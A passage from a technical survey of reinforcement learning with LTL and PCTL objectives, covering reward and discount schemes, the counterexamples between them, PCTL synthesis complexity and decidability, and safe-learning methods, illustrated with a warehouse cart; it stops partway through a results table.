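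Q-learning then runs on pairs of an environment state and an automaton state. The program doesn't have to construct the product MDP, because it can update the automaton's state by reading the label of each new environment state. The agent also has to learn when to take the LDBA's jumps. A wrong jump spoils the rest of the episode, but the automaton returns to its initial state for the next one.

The reward depends on the frontier as well as on these two states. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that, for the automata they use, the automaton's state already determines the frontier. Otherwise, the agent would need the frontier as additional memory.

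Their main theorem states that if some policy can satisfy the formula, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof treats the expected discounted reward as proportional to the probability of reaching an accepting end component, but the reward also depends on how soon and how often the agent visits the accepting sets.

Suppose each pass of the shelves earns a reward of 1 and the first pass happens immediately. The short route is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9γ) and the long one 0.95/(1 − γ²). As before, the learner prefers the wrong route unless γ exceeds about 0.91. If the long route passed the shelves only every tenth step, the threshold would be about 0.989. A designer who doesn't know the warehouse can't calculate either threshold.

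In this example, a high enough γ solves the problem because the total reward is bounded on the short route and unbounded on the long one. This no longer works when both options have a positive probability of success.

### A counterexample and the reply

Hahn and colleagues published an example in which no discount factor below 1 may work. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, restate it in a general form and respond to it. The agent chooses once between two actions:

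- "Right" leads with probability 1 − ν to a place where the agent earns r at every step, and otherwise to a dead end.
- "Left" leads with certainty to a cycle where it earns r at every third step.

Left is the better choice, because it satisfies the formula with probability 1. Its discounted reward is γ²r/(1 − γ³), and that of right is (1 − ν)r/(1 − γ). Left therefore has the higher reward only if

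γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) > 1 − ν

The left side is always below 1/3 when γ is below 1. If ν is less than 2/3, the learner goes right whatever the discount factor. The same example is also a counterexample to the Rabin reward when the dead end carries no penalty.

Hasanbeig and colleagues reply that their algorithm can use γ = 1 because its episodes are finite, and they calculate that left then earns more. Their calculation gives each action n chances at a reward, which take 3n steps for left but only n for right. The counterexample still holds when the episodes are equally long. With ν = 0.5 and 300 steps, left earns 100 rewards and right earns an average of 150.

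*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, the later and longer version of Hasanbeig and colleagues' work, suggests a better answer as an option. The discount factor depends on the state, and is a constant η below 1 when the agent earns a reward and 1 at all other times. Every run that earns rewards forever is then worth r/(1 − η), however far apart the rewards are, and left is better than right for every ν above 0. The paper nevertheless reports a single γ of 0.9 for its grid and game experiments.

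### Turning the task into reaching a target

Hahn and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a target state to the product MDP. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ and continues as usual with probability ζ. The agent's only aim is to reach the target, which amounts to a reward of 1 on arrival and no discounting.

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1, because it gets infinitely many chances. A run with only a few accepting transitions probably misses it if ζ is close to 1. On the long route, the probability of reaching the target is 0.95 for every ζ. On the short route it is (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.9ζ), which is 0.53 for ζ = 0.9, 0.09 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.01 for ζ = 0.999. The learner prefers the long route once ζ exceeds about 0.34.

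*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) states the theorem in full. If the automaton is good for MDPs, in the sense explained earlier, then there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the target also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The proof uses accepting end components, but the learning algorithm doesn't need to find them.

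The option with η is closely related to Hahn's version. If r = 1 and η = ζ, then (1 − η) times the expected reward equals the probability of reaching Hahn's target. Hahn's version represents the discount as a random event instead of applying it within the sum of rewards.

Bozkurt and colleagues object that Q-learning without discounting can settle on wrong values. Suppose the cart can wait at the dock, and its first few trips on the long route happen to succeed, so the estimate for that route rises to almost 1. The estimate for waiting also rises, because each update moves it towards the highest estimate at the dock. When the cart falls on later trips, the long route's estimate drops to 0.95. The estimate for waiting stays where it is, because it is now the highest at the dock and is updated towards itself. A cart that always takes the action with the highest estimate will then never leave.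 The reduction to a target is mathematically correct, but ordinary Q-learning may fail to solve the reduced problem.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues keep every discount factor below 1, which guarantees that Q-learning has only one solution to converge to. They use two factors, γ_B for accepting states and γ for all others:

| State | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
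| Any other | 0 | γ |

The factor γ must be much closer to 1 than γ_B is. Formally, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) must tend to 0 as γ tends to 1. By their theorem, the value of every policy then tends to its satisfaction probability. So above some threshold for γ, a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability.

The proof compares two kinds of runs. Suppose a run ends up in a loop that contains an accepting state, to which it returns after n steps on average. The value of that state is at least

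1 / (1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) − n(1 − γ))

and this tends to 1 under the condition on the two factors. With a single discount factor, a loop that reaches an accepting state at exactly every n-th step would have a value that tends to 1/n, which is why the ordinary discounted reward favours frequent visits. A run that ends up in a loop without accepting states collects only a few rewards of size 1 − γ_B, and their sum tends to 0.

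The experiments use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. If the accepting state recurs every ten steps, the loop's value is at least 0.99. If it recurs only every 1,000 steps, the value is about 0.5, and the learner would prefer a fast gamble that succeeds with probability 0.6. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because these discount factors may be below its threshold. The proof derives that threshold from the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies, which is unknown when the transition probabilities must be learned.

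### Average reward

Another way to remove the dependence on a discount factor is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) takes this up for continuing tasks, which do not divide into episodes. (Omega-regular objectives are the tasks that a Büchi automaton can express, which include all LTL formulas.)

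With a reward of 1 per pass, the short route has an average reward of 0 and the long route 0.475, which ranks them correctly. But the average still measures how often accepting transitions occur. Hahn and colleagues point out that a policy guaranteed to take an accepting transition every ten steps is better than one that, with probability 0.5, takes one at every step and otherwise never does. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so the worse policy ranks higher.

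A reward with memory, produced by a finite-state machine, can correct this. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with such rewards, every task of this kind translates into an average-reward problem whose optimal policies are also optimal for the original task. The paper also shows that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit by solving a sequence of discounted problems more and more accurately.

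The next table applies the different rewards to the two routes and to Hahn's example with ν = 0.5. In each pair of columns, the second policy is the right choice.

| Objective | Short route | Long route | Right (fast gamble) | Left (slow but certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward 1 per visit, γ = 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Reward 1 per visit, γ = 0.99 | 9.2 | 47.7 | 50 | 33 |
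| Average of the same reward | 0 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Reaching a target, ζ = 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two factors, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.09 | 0.949 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

### Experiments on grids and games

The experiments in this part all use tables of values. (Neural networks replace the tables in later work on larger problems.)

The main test by Hasanbeig and colleagues is a slippery 40 × 40 grid where a robot can move in four directions or stay put. An action works as intended with probability 0.85, and otherwise the robot ends up in a random neighbouring square or stays where it is. One formula requires the robot to reach a target and remain there while avoiding unsafe squares, and another adds an area that it must visit first. Hasanbeig and colleagues show successful paths for both tasks after 400,000 learning steps. On the second task, path length settled after about 400 episodes,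 while standard Q-learning found no stable policy.

These results do not show that the learned policies have the highest possible satisfaction probability. With γ = 0.9, a ten-step detour reduces the discounted reward by 65%. A policy that maximises this reward would therefore take a shortcut that fails 60% of the time rather than a safe path ten steps longer.

A second test uses the video game Pacman, with more than 80,000 states and a difficult starting position. Each ghost chases the player with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves at random. The formula requires the player to eat two pieces of food in either order and never meet a ghost. The method found a stable winning policy after about 80,000 episodes according to the later paper, and about 20,000 according to the 2018 version. Q-learning with a reward only for winning did not find one in either version.

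For the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must fetch a key before opening a door, the screen was reduced to about 700,000 states and the agent was limited to 6 of the 18 actions. It opened the door after 10,000 episodes, which took more than a day on a desktop computer. The paper compares this with a deep Q-network, a neural-network learner that scores zero on average in this game. The two learners had very different help, since the deep Q-network learns from the raw screen and is not told about the key.

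The claim of a tenfold saving in iterations comes from a single comparison with the method of Sadigh and colleagues on a 5 × 5 grid, which is thin evidence for a general speed-up. The robot must keep visiting areas A and B forever and avoid area C. The Rabin automaton has 6 states and gives a product of 150 states, while the LDBA has 3 and gives 75. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that their method found in 50 iterations the same paths that the earlier method found in 600. Halving the number of states doesn't obviously explain a twelvefold saving. It is also unclear what counts as an iteration. Fifty single steps would not be enough to visit 75 states even once, so an iteration must be longer here than in the 40 × 40 experiment, and the two papers may count iterations differently.

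Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues add uncertainty about the labels. Their robot moves on a 10 × 10 grid where a user and two targets appear in different squares with unknown probabilities. The robot must photograph one target and return to the user again and again, visit the other target at some point, and avoid obstacles. With reliable movement, the agent learned a policy with satisfaction probability 1 in 260,000 episodes, or about 30 minutes. With a 20% chance of a wrong move, every trip carries some risk of hitting an obstacle, so the highest possible satisfaction probability is 0, and learning took 800,000 episodes.

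Bozkurt and colleagues use smaller grids but report estimated values that readers can compare with the true probabilities. In one test, a robot on a grid of 20 squares must enter a safe square and stay there without touching an unsafe one. The shortest path has a 0.2 risk of failure. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy correctly takes a detour that succeeds with probability 1. The estimates are least accurate next to the unsafe squares, where a run's return is either about 1 or exactly 0.

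Their other test uses a much longer formula. A robot must go back and forth between a baby and a charger, avoid a danger zone, and fetch an adult if the baby has woken up. The LDBA has 47 states, and the product has 940. The learned policy behaves correctly in the four automaton states that the robot visits most.

### Computing the satisfaction probability during learning

An ordinary discounted reward doesn't tell the designer how likely the agent is to satisfy the formula. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore calculate this probability in parallel with Q-learning. The program counts transitions and estimates their probabilities P̄ as Fu and Topcu do. It also stores a number W for every product state, which starts at 0 if the automaton can no longer accept and at 1 otherwise. After each step, it updates the state that the agent has just left:

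W(x) ← max_a Σ_x′ P̄(x′ | x, a) · W(x′)

On the short route, each update multiplies W by about 0.9, so W tends to 0. At the dock, W tends to 0.95. In two of the grid experiments, the results matched those that the model checker PRISM computed from the true probabilities.

The paper calls the learned policy "certified", but the update takes the maximum over all actions, so W estimates what the best policy could achieve. The policy from Q-learning may do worse, and the comparison with PRISM would not reveal this shortfall. Replacing the maximum with the learned policy's own action would address this.

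The calculation can also get the maximum wrong. Suppose the cart can enter a loading bay that has no exit and no shelves. The automaton stays at "waiting", from which it could still accept if the cart ever saw a shelf, so W starts at 1 in the bay and stays at 1, although the true probability is 0. The convergence proof assumes that the equations for W have only one solution, but they have more than one inside an end component, as in the planning problem.

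The certificate also removes part of the advantage of a model-free method, because the program has to store the transition counts. Bozkurt's design does not need these counts because its Q-values directly approximate the satisfaction probabilities, although the accuracy depends on the two discount factors.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

In all of these experiments, the agent can fail thousands of times and start again. A real cart may not get another episode after falling down the stairs, so its goal is to satisfy the formula on its only run, including while it is still learning.

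Bayes-adaptive methods treat this as a planning problem. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it after every observation. The planner includes this distribution in the state, along with the automaton's state, so that an action's value accounts for what the agent might learn from it. Fu and Topcu also describe the agent's counts as a belief of this kind, but they use it only to estimate probabilities.

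Suppose one route satisfies the task with probability 0.6. Another has a new floor, and its success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average for the new floor is 0.5, so a cart that must choose immediately should take the first route. If the cart can first test the same floor material in a safe corner and find out which case holds, it should, because its success probability rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The test doesn't advance the automaton, so a reward for automaton progress gives the cart no direct reason to run it. Planning over beliefs is computationally difficult because every new observation can lead to a different belief, so the number of combined states grows rapidly with the length of the run.

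## Probabilistic computation tree logic: finding a policy in a known process

When chance affects every move, some rules cannot be kept with certainty, and even the policy most likely to keep them may be too risky. Researchers who specify tasks in PCTL therefore include in the rule the acceptable risk, the states where that limit applies, and the time allowed. For example, the charger rule from the cart's list requires that, wherever the cart is, it has at least a 0.95 chance of reaching the charger within 10 steps.

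Kučera and Stražovský, in *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, give a similar example from system design. At least 98% of runs must spend no more than 3% of their time in dangerous states. (This needs an extension of PCTL with long-run averages.)

### State formulas and path formulas

PCTL has two kinds of formulas:

Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈p[φ]

φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ

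Here *a* is a label, ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p is a number between 0 and 1, and k is a number of steps. A state formula Φ is true or false of a state. A path formula φ is true or false of a run and can appear only inside the operator P. The formula P≥p[φ] is true of a state if the runs that start there satisfy φ with probability at least p.

"Next" and "until" mean the same as in LTL. The bounded until, Φ U≤k Ψ, requires Ψ to become true within k steps and Φ to hold until then. F≤k Ψ is short for true U≤k Ψ. "Always Φ", written G Φ, is the complement of F ¬Φ, so P≥p[G Φ] means P≤1−p[F ¬Φ].

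A single P in front of an LTL formula limits the probability of the whole run. In PCTL every temporal operator has its own P, and one P can contain another. The charger rule becomes:

P≥1[G P≥0.95[F≤10 charger]]

The inner formula picks out the states from which the charger is close enough, and the outer formula requires the cart to stay in those states with probability 1. The two thresholds can differ. An outer threshold of 0.9 would allow a 10% chance of ever entering a state that fails the inner formula.

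### Checking a policy from the inside out

The checking algorithm works on the Markov chain of a fixed policy. It starts with the smallest subformulas, marks the states where each is true, and then uses these marks as labels when it checks the next larger formula.

Suppose a policy sends the cart from the dock to an aisle, but with probability 0.04 the cart rolls into a corridor with no way back. From the aisle it reaches the charger with probability 0.8 at each step, and otherwise its wheels slip and it stays where it is. From the charger it returns to the aisle. Let x_k(s) be the probability of reaching the charger from s within k steps. It is 1 at the charger, 0 everywhere else when k = 0, and otherwise

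x_k(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) · x_{k−1}(s′)

| Steps allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aisle | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.922 | 0.960 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inner formula is therefore true at the charger, in the aisle and at the dock, but false in the corridor. The probability of staying in the first three places forever is 1 from the charger and the aisle, but 0.96 from the dock. The full rule fails at the dock but would hold there if the outer threshold were 0.95.

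For an until without a step limit, the equation is the same but has no index k, and it can have several solutions, as in the planning problem for LTL. Kučera and Stražovský take the smallest solution between 0 and 1, which is the standard remedy. For the corridor, this gives the correct value, 0. The whole check takes time polynomial in the size of the chain.

### One policy for each operator, or one for all

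When the policy is not fixed, there are two problems, checking and synthesis. *On the Markovian Randomized Strategy of Controller for Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Han and Lu, 2006) defines checking so that P≥p[φ] is true of a state if φ has probability at least p there under *every* policy. The checking algorithm needs only the lowest probability that any policy gives, and some memoryless deterministic policy always attains it. The algorithm repeats this for each operator, and the worst policy may differ from one operator to another. In synthesis, a single policy must make the whole formula true. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the essential difference between the two problems.

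One decision is enough to show the difference. Suppose a cart at a junction can turn left into bay a or right into bay b, where it stays. The owner wants to spread the wear between the bays and sets this rule:

P≥0.5[F a] ∧ P≥0.5[F b]

If the cart turns left with probability x, it reaches a with probability x and b with probability 1 − x. A deterministic policy has x = 0 or x = 1, so it breaks one half of the rule. A policy that flips a fair coin has x = 0.5 and satisfies both halves. If the owner raises both thresholds to 0.6, no policy works, because the two probabilities would have to add up to at least 1.2. Yet one policy reaches a with probability 1 and another reaches b with probability 1, so an algorithm that chose the best policy for each half separately would wrongly report that the rule is achievable.

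Negation also works differently in the two problems. Under any one policy, exactly one of P≥0.5[F a] and P<0.5[F a] is true at the junction. Under the definition by Chen and colleagues, neither is true there, because always turning right violates the first and always turning left violates the second.

Other rules require memory. Suppose shelves A and B are on opposite sides of an aisle, and a cart in the aisle must be certain to reach A within one step and B within three. It can go to A, back to the aisle, and then to B. A memoryless policy must use the same probabilities on both visits to the aisle. To guarantee reaching A in the first step, it must always choose A, so the cart never reaches B. *Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and colleagues, 2004) examines how the type of policy affects PCTL synthesis.

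When a rule has only one probability operator, with a lower limit, checking and synthesis become the same problem. Finding the policy with the highest probability solves both, because if that policy falls below the limit, every other policy does too. Early robot control with PCTL worked this way. In 2010, Lahijanian and colleagues adapted PCTL checking to find the policy that gives a robot with noisy movement the best chance of completing its task.

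### The difficulty for each type of policy

The next table gives the complexity of deciding whether a policy of each type can satisfy a given PCTL formula.

| Policies allowed | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete |
| Memoryless, randomised | Solvable in exponential time |
| Memory of a size fixed in advance | Solvable |
| Finite memory of any size | Undecidable |
| Any use of the history, deterministic or randomised | Undecidable |

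There are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess one and check it in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. Baier and colleagues proved that the problem is also NP-hard, so no deterministic algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

There are infinitely many memoryless randomised policies, so Kučera and Stražovský treat the unknown action probabilities as variables and write a statement about real numbers that is true exactly when a suitable policy exists. Algorithms for deciding whether such statements are true give the exponential bound. Some later papers cite a better bound, polynomial memory (PSPACE), but Bordais and colleagues found no convincing argument for it in the original work.

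Part of the difficulty is that a formula can force a policy to use irrational probabilities. *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2006) gives a formula that requires three action probabilities x, y and z to satisfy xy = yz = zx = 1/2, so all three must equal √(1/2), about 0.707.

Such a policy is fragile, and so is the fair coin at the junction, since any change in x breaks the rule. Kučera and Stražovský therefore also look for policies that still work when their own action probabilities change by up to δ and the transition probabilities by up to ε. With thresholds of 0.4 at the junction, the fair coin tolerates a δ of 0.1. They prove that an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether such a policy exists. Under their definition, impossible transitions stay impossible, so it doesn't cover cases like the 0.001 risk on the long route's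 loop.

Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2017), in *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints*, show that the problem remains solvable for PCTL\* when the policy has a fixed amount of memory. PCTL\* contains PCTL and also allows LTL formulas inside P. Their algorithm expands the formula step by step into a system of equations and inequalities whose solutions are the policies. They proved the method correct but had not implemented it.

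### What the 2006 proof covers

Recent papers disagree about the last row of the table. Bordais and colleagues call PCTL synthesis "highly undecidable" for both types of history-dependent policy. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, list the randomised case as unknown. They say the undecidability proof is for a slightly larger logic with step limits, although their introduction calls the general problem undecidable. Both papers rely on the 2006 work by Brázdil and colleagues.

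That work settles the question because its theorem is about plain PCTL. The formulas in the proof use "eventually" with probability exactly 5/8, exactly 1 or above 0, and "always" with probability 1. None has a step limit, and "exactly 5/8" combines "at least 5/8" with "at most 5/8". The table entry in the 2025 paper should therefore be "undecidable".

The proof turns a simple kind of computer program into an MDP and a formula. The program has two counters, which it can increase, decrease and test for zero, and it may sometimes choose between two next instructions. The policy represents a counter's value by how many times in a row it makes a certain choice, with a probability of 1/2 of getting to choose again each time. The formula has to check that the policy copies these values correctly from one step of the program to the next. In a simplified version of the construction, a policy that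 chooses I times at one point and J times at another reaches a certain label with probability

1/2 + 2^−(I+4) − 2^−(J+4)

This equals 1/2 exactly when I = J, so a condition on one probability can test whether two whole numbers of any size are equal. A policy that satisfies the full formula exists if and only if the program has a run that returns to its first instruction infinitely often, and no algorithm can decide for all programs whether such a run exists. One part of the formula forbids random choices, so the theorem also holds when randomised policies are allowed.

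"Highly" undecidable means that the problem is harder than deciding whether a program halts. No search procedure can confirm every case in which a policy exists. If policies are restricted to finite memory of any size, a search can confirm these cases by trying the policies one after another, but it may run forever when no such policy exists.

*The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proves that it is also highly undecidable whether there is a Markov chain that makes a given PCTL formula true. Bordais and colleagues, who still described this question as open in 2022, point out that it reduces to synthesis, so synthesis must be undecidable too.

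### Restrictions that make synthesis solvable

The undecidability proof needs a threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera show in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes* that synthesis with history-dependent policies takes exponential time if every threshold is 0 or 1. Even then, the policy may need unlimited memory. In an example from the 2006 paper, the policy repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky move. Both lead right with probability 3/4; otherwise, the safe move leads left and the risky one ends in "stop". The rule requires a positive probability of never stopping while stopping remains possible at every moment.

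A policy can satisfy this rule by tracking how many more right moves than left moves have occurred and taking the risky move only when the difference is 0. The run then has probability 2/3 of never stopping, but at every point it could still return to a difference of 0 and stop. If the policy has finite memory, the run is certain either to stop or to reach a point from which it cannot stop.

These restricted thresholds exclude the charger rule, whose threshold is 0.95. Bordais and colleagues study rules of this form, which require a condition with a step limit to hold in every state the policy can reach. For deterministic policies with memory, their algorithm decides in doubly exponential time whether the cart can keep such a rule. For randomised policies, they give a procedure that eventually confirms that no policy can keep the rule if none can, but may run forever if one can. This procedure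 covers rules like the charger rule, whose inner condition contains no further probability operator and uses ≥ rather than >.

Linear programming solves another class, multi-objective avoidance. A rule in this class limits the risk for several forbidden areas at once:

P≥p₁[G ¬a₁] ∧ … ∧ P≥pₙ[G ¬aₙ]

As with cost budgets, the variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. If the state also records which areas the cart has entered, every limit is linear in these variables. At the junction, avoiding b is the same as going to a, so the program has only two variables, x_left and x_right. They must add up to 1, with x_left at least p₁ and x_right at least p₂, which is possible exactly when p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Ohlmann and colleagues list this class as solvable in polynomial time. But recording the visited areas can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ, so long lists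 of areas that the cart can enter and leave again may still require a lot of computation.

### Continuing PCTL

Ohlmann and colleagues extend multi-objective avoidance to nested rules. Their fragment, Continuing PCTL, has this grammar:

Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ ∧ Φ | P≥q[Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)]

W is the weak until, as in the crossing rule, but here Φ₁ must still hold at the moment when Φ₂ becomes true. "Always" is the special case in which Φ₂ is false. The fragment has no "or", no "next" and no step limits, so it does not contain the charger rule, but it can limit the risk of getting into risky situations:

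P≥0.65[G P≥0.6[G ¬stairs]]

This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.65, the cart always stays in states from which it has at least a 0.6 chance of avoiding the stairs.

The policy with the lowest overall risk of reaching the stairs may not satisfy the rule. Suppose one path has a 0.5 chance of leading onto a ledge, from which the cart falls half the time, and is otherwise safe. Another path always crosses a ramp, where the cart falls with probability 0.3. The first path avoids the stairs with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.7. But a cart on the ledge has only a 0.5 chance of avoiding the stairs, which violates the inner condition, so the first path satisfies that condition throughout with probability 0.5. On the second path, the chance of avoiding the stairs stays at 0.7 until the cart has crossed the ramp, and the inner condition fails only if the cart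 falls. The second path therefore satisfies the inner condition throughout with probability 0.7, and it is the only one of the two that satisfies the rule.

The synthesis algorithm is a form of value iteration that stores a set of achievable combinations for each state instead of a single value. Each combination lists a probability for every path formula and a truth value for every state formula. The algorithm starts with combinations that a policy can achieve with certainty by staying forever in states with suitable labels. In each round, it considers every way of randomising over the actions and picks one stored combination for each possible next state. The new probability for Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂) is then

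- 0 if Φ₁ is false in the present state,
- 1 if Φ₁ and Φ₂ are both true there, and
- the average of the next states' probabilities otherwise.

A formula P≥q[φ] is true when the probability of φ is at least q. The algorithm keeps only the combinations of probabilities that no other combination improves on, and stops when the initial state has one that meets all the thresholds. The resulting policy uses the current combination as its memory. In each new state, it switches to the combination that the algorithm picked for that state, so one policy satisfies all the operators together.

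Ohlmann and colleagues prove that every combination the algorithm finds is achievable by some policy. They also prove that the algorithm finds a suitable policy after finitely many rounds if the rule would still be achievable with every threshold slightly higher, a condition they call the generalised Slater assumption. The fair coin at the junction violates this assumption because neither threshold of 0.5 can rise unless the other falls. The algorithm would still find the coin in its first round, but the theorem does not guarantee this. If no policy can satisfy the rule, the algorithm as published never stops, so it does not fully decide whether a policy exists.

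The experiments use two small grids. In the first, with 7 × 7 squares, a robot must choose between two corridors on either side of a wall. The floor is much more slippery near the left edge. The inner threshold is 0.6, and the algorithm maximises the probability of never entering a state that falls below it. The best policy takes the right corridor, even though the left one has a lower overall risk of reaching an unsafe square. In the second grid, which has 9 × 10 squares and a hole in the wall, the achievable combinations do not form a convex set, so the average of two of them may not be achievable. Linear programming relies on convexity, so it does not carry over to nested rules.

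## Learning policies under probability limits written in PCTL

The synthesis algorithms for PCTL need the transition probabilities. A cart that doesn't know them has to learn from samples how likely each accident is, and has to act while its estimates are still poor. Researchers have used PCTL to test candidate policies, choose what an agent practises next, and block risky actions.

Most of this work uses very little of PCTL. The typical rule is a single limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state:

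P≤p[F stairs]

These methods handle only formulas in which no probability operator contains another, so they do not cover the charger rule, which requires a 0.95 chance of reaching the charger from every state the cart visits.

### Searching for a policy and testing it

Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether any policy satisfies an "until" formula with a probability above p. An example is reaching the charger within 10 steps without touching the stairs. For every state s, action a and number of remaining steps h, their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable probability of success. It counts where each action leads, turns the counts into estimated transition probabilities P̂, and works upwards from h = 1:

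Q_{h+1}(s, a) = Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V_h(s′) ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

Here V_h(s′) is the matching bound for the best action in the next state s′, N is the number of times the algorithm has tried a in s, and δ is the error probability allowed for this one interval. The algorithm then samples the action with the highest upper bound. That action is either good or has been tried only a few times, and more samples help tell which. The algorithm stops and returns "yes" when the lower bound for the start state exceeds p, or "no" when the upper bound falls below p.

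Suppose the cart has one step left, and an action has reached the charger in 80 of 100 tries. With δ = 0.05, its success probability lies between about 0.66 and 0.94. This is enough to show that the action meets a threshold of 0.6, but not whether it meets 0.9. After 10,000 tries at the same success rate, the interval narrows to between 0.786 and 0.814, which shows that the action falls short of 0.9. The margins add up over multiple steps, so a 10-step rule needs many more samples.

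For rules without a step limit, the algorithm checks the rule and its negation in parallel, using increasing step limits. The probability of success within H steps never falls as H increases, so the rule holds if that probability exceeds p for any H. This version requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities.

Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops with probability 1, provided the best probability is not exactly p, and they bound its error by the sum of the errors allowed for all the intervals. The proof of the error bound has a gap. The inequality behind the intervals holds for a number of samples fixed in advance, but the algorithm checks the intervals after every round and stops as soon as they determine the answer. Each extra check is another chance for an interval to miss the true value, so the intervals would have to be somewhat wider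 for the bound to hold. Despite this gap, every test run on 19 small models gave the correct answer.

Finding a good policy was usually much easier than proving that none existed. On a random MDP with 40 states, five actions and a limit of 10 steps, the best achievable probability was about 0.167. The algorithm needed about 390 rounds and 27 seconds to find that some policy exceeds 0.08. It needed about 31,000 rounds and 35 minutes to show that no policy reaches 0.26, because it had to bound every alternative.

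In this version of PCTL, each probability operator refers to the best or worst policy for that operator alone. The method therefore finds a policy for one operator but does not solve the synthesis problem for rules with several operators, such as the earlier rule about bays a and b.

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Model Checking* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) adds a required confidence to the probability limit. For example, the designer must be 98% confident that an episode will stay safe with probability at least 0.85. The 0.85 allows for randomness in the environment, while the 98% allows for the learner's limited data. Episodes have a maximum length, so each one either satisfies or violates the formula.

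The check first treats every satisfaction probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s safe and v unsafe episodes, the updated belief is a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and the confidence is the share of this distribution above 0.85. A policy passes if its first 24 episodes are all safe, since the confidence is then 1 − 0.85²⁵, or about 0.983. It fails if its first two episodes are unsafe.

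The same confidence also determines how the learner weights reward and safety during training. While it is below 98%, the learner only tries to reduce violations. Above that level, the weight on reward grows in proportion, so at 99% the learner weights reward and safety equally. But the counts behind this confidence include episodes from earlier versions of the policy, so they give little information about a policy that has just changed. Belzner and Wirsing therefore also run the check on fixed policies outside the training loop, every 1,000 episodes.

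The experiments covered two tasks. In one, an agent follows a randomly moving particle as closely as possible but may come too close only a limited number of times. The share of safe episodes settled just above 0.85. A variant that used the raw proportion of safe episodes instead of the confidence was more cautious than necessary and earned less reward. In the other task, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid with a moving obstacle. It easily exceeded the required 0.9, because reaching the target quickly also avoids collisions. The method gives no guarantee during training, and on the particle task it could still produce policies that broke the rule. The final check can reject such a policy, but only after the accidents in training have happened.

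### Practising on counterexamples

A failed check can also help identify what the agent should practise. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023), the agent alternates between exploring the real environment and training in small simulations of that environment's most dangerous parts.

The agent explores with ordinary Q-learning, or with a deep Q-network when the states are continuous. After each episode, a Bayesian test updates the estimated probability of a violation. If the evidence that this probability exceeds the limit becomes strong enough, exploration stops and the repair begins:

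1. The program builds a simplified MDP from the recorded runs. It draws boxes around the unsafe states seen so far, merges neighbouring regions that behave alike, and estimates the transition probabilities from frequencies. Every known unsafe state stays inside an unsafe box, though some safe states may end up there too.
2. A model checker tests P≤λ[F unsafe] on the simplified MDP. If the rule fails, an optimiser looks for a counterexample, which is a smallest part of the MDP in which the risk already exceeds λ. It then excludes some of the actions it has used and searches again, to find different ways of failing.
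3. The agent trains inside these counterexamples by replaying recorded transitions. It receives a penalty when it reaches an unsafe state, which lowers the Q-values of the actions that led there.

The agent then returns to the real environment. In step 2, the checker examines what any policy could do in the simplified MDP, so a counterexample may contain actions that the agent would rarely choose. For tabular learners, the optimiser can favour actions with high Q-values.

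| Environment | Required safe rate | Standard learner | With counterexamples | Reward, standard | Reward, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
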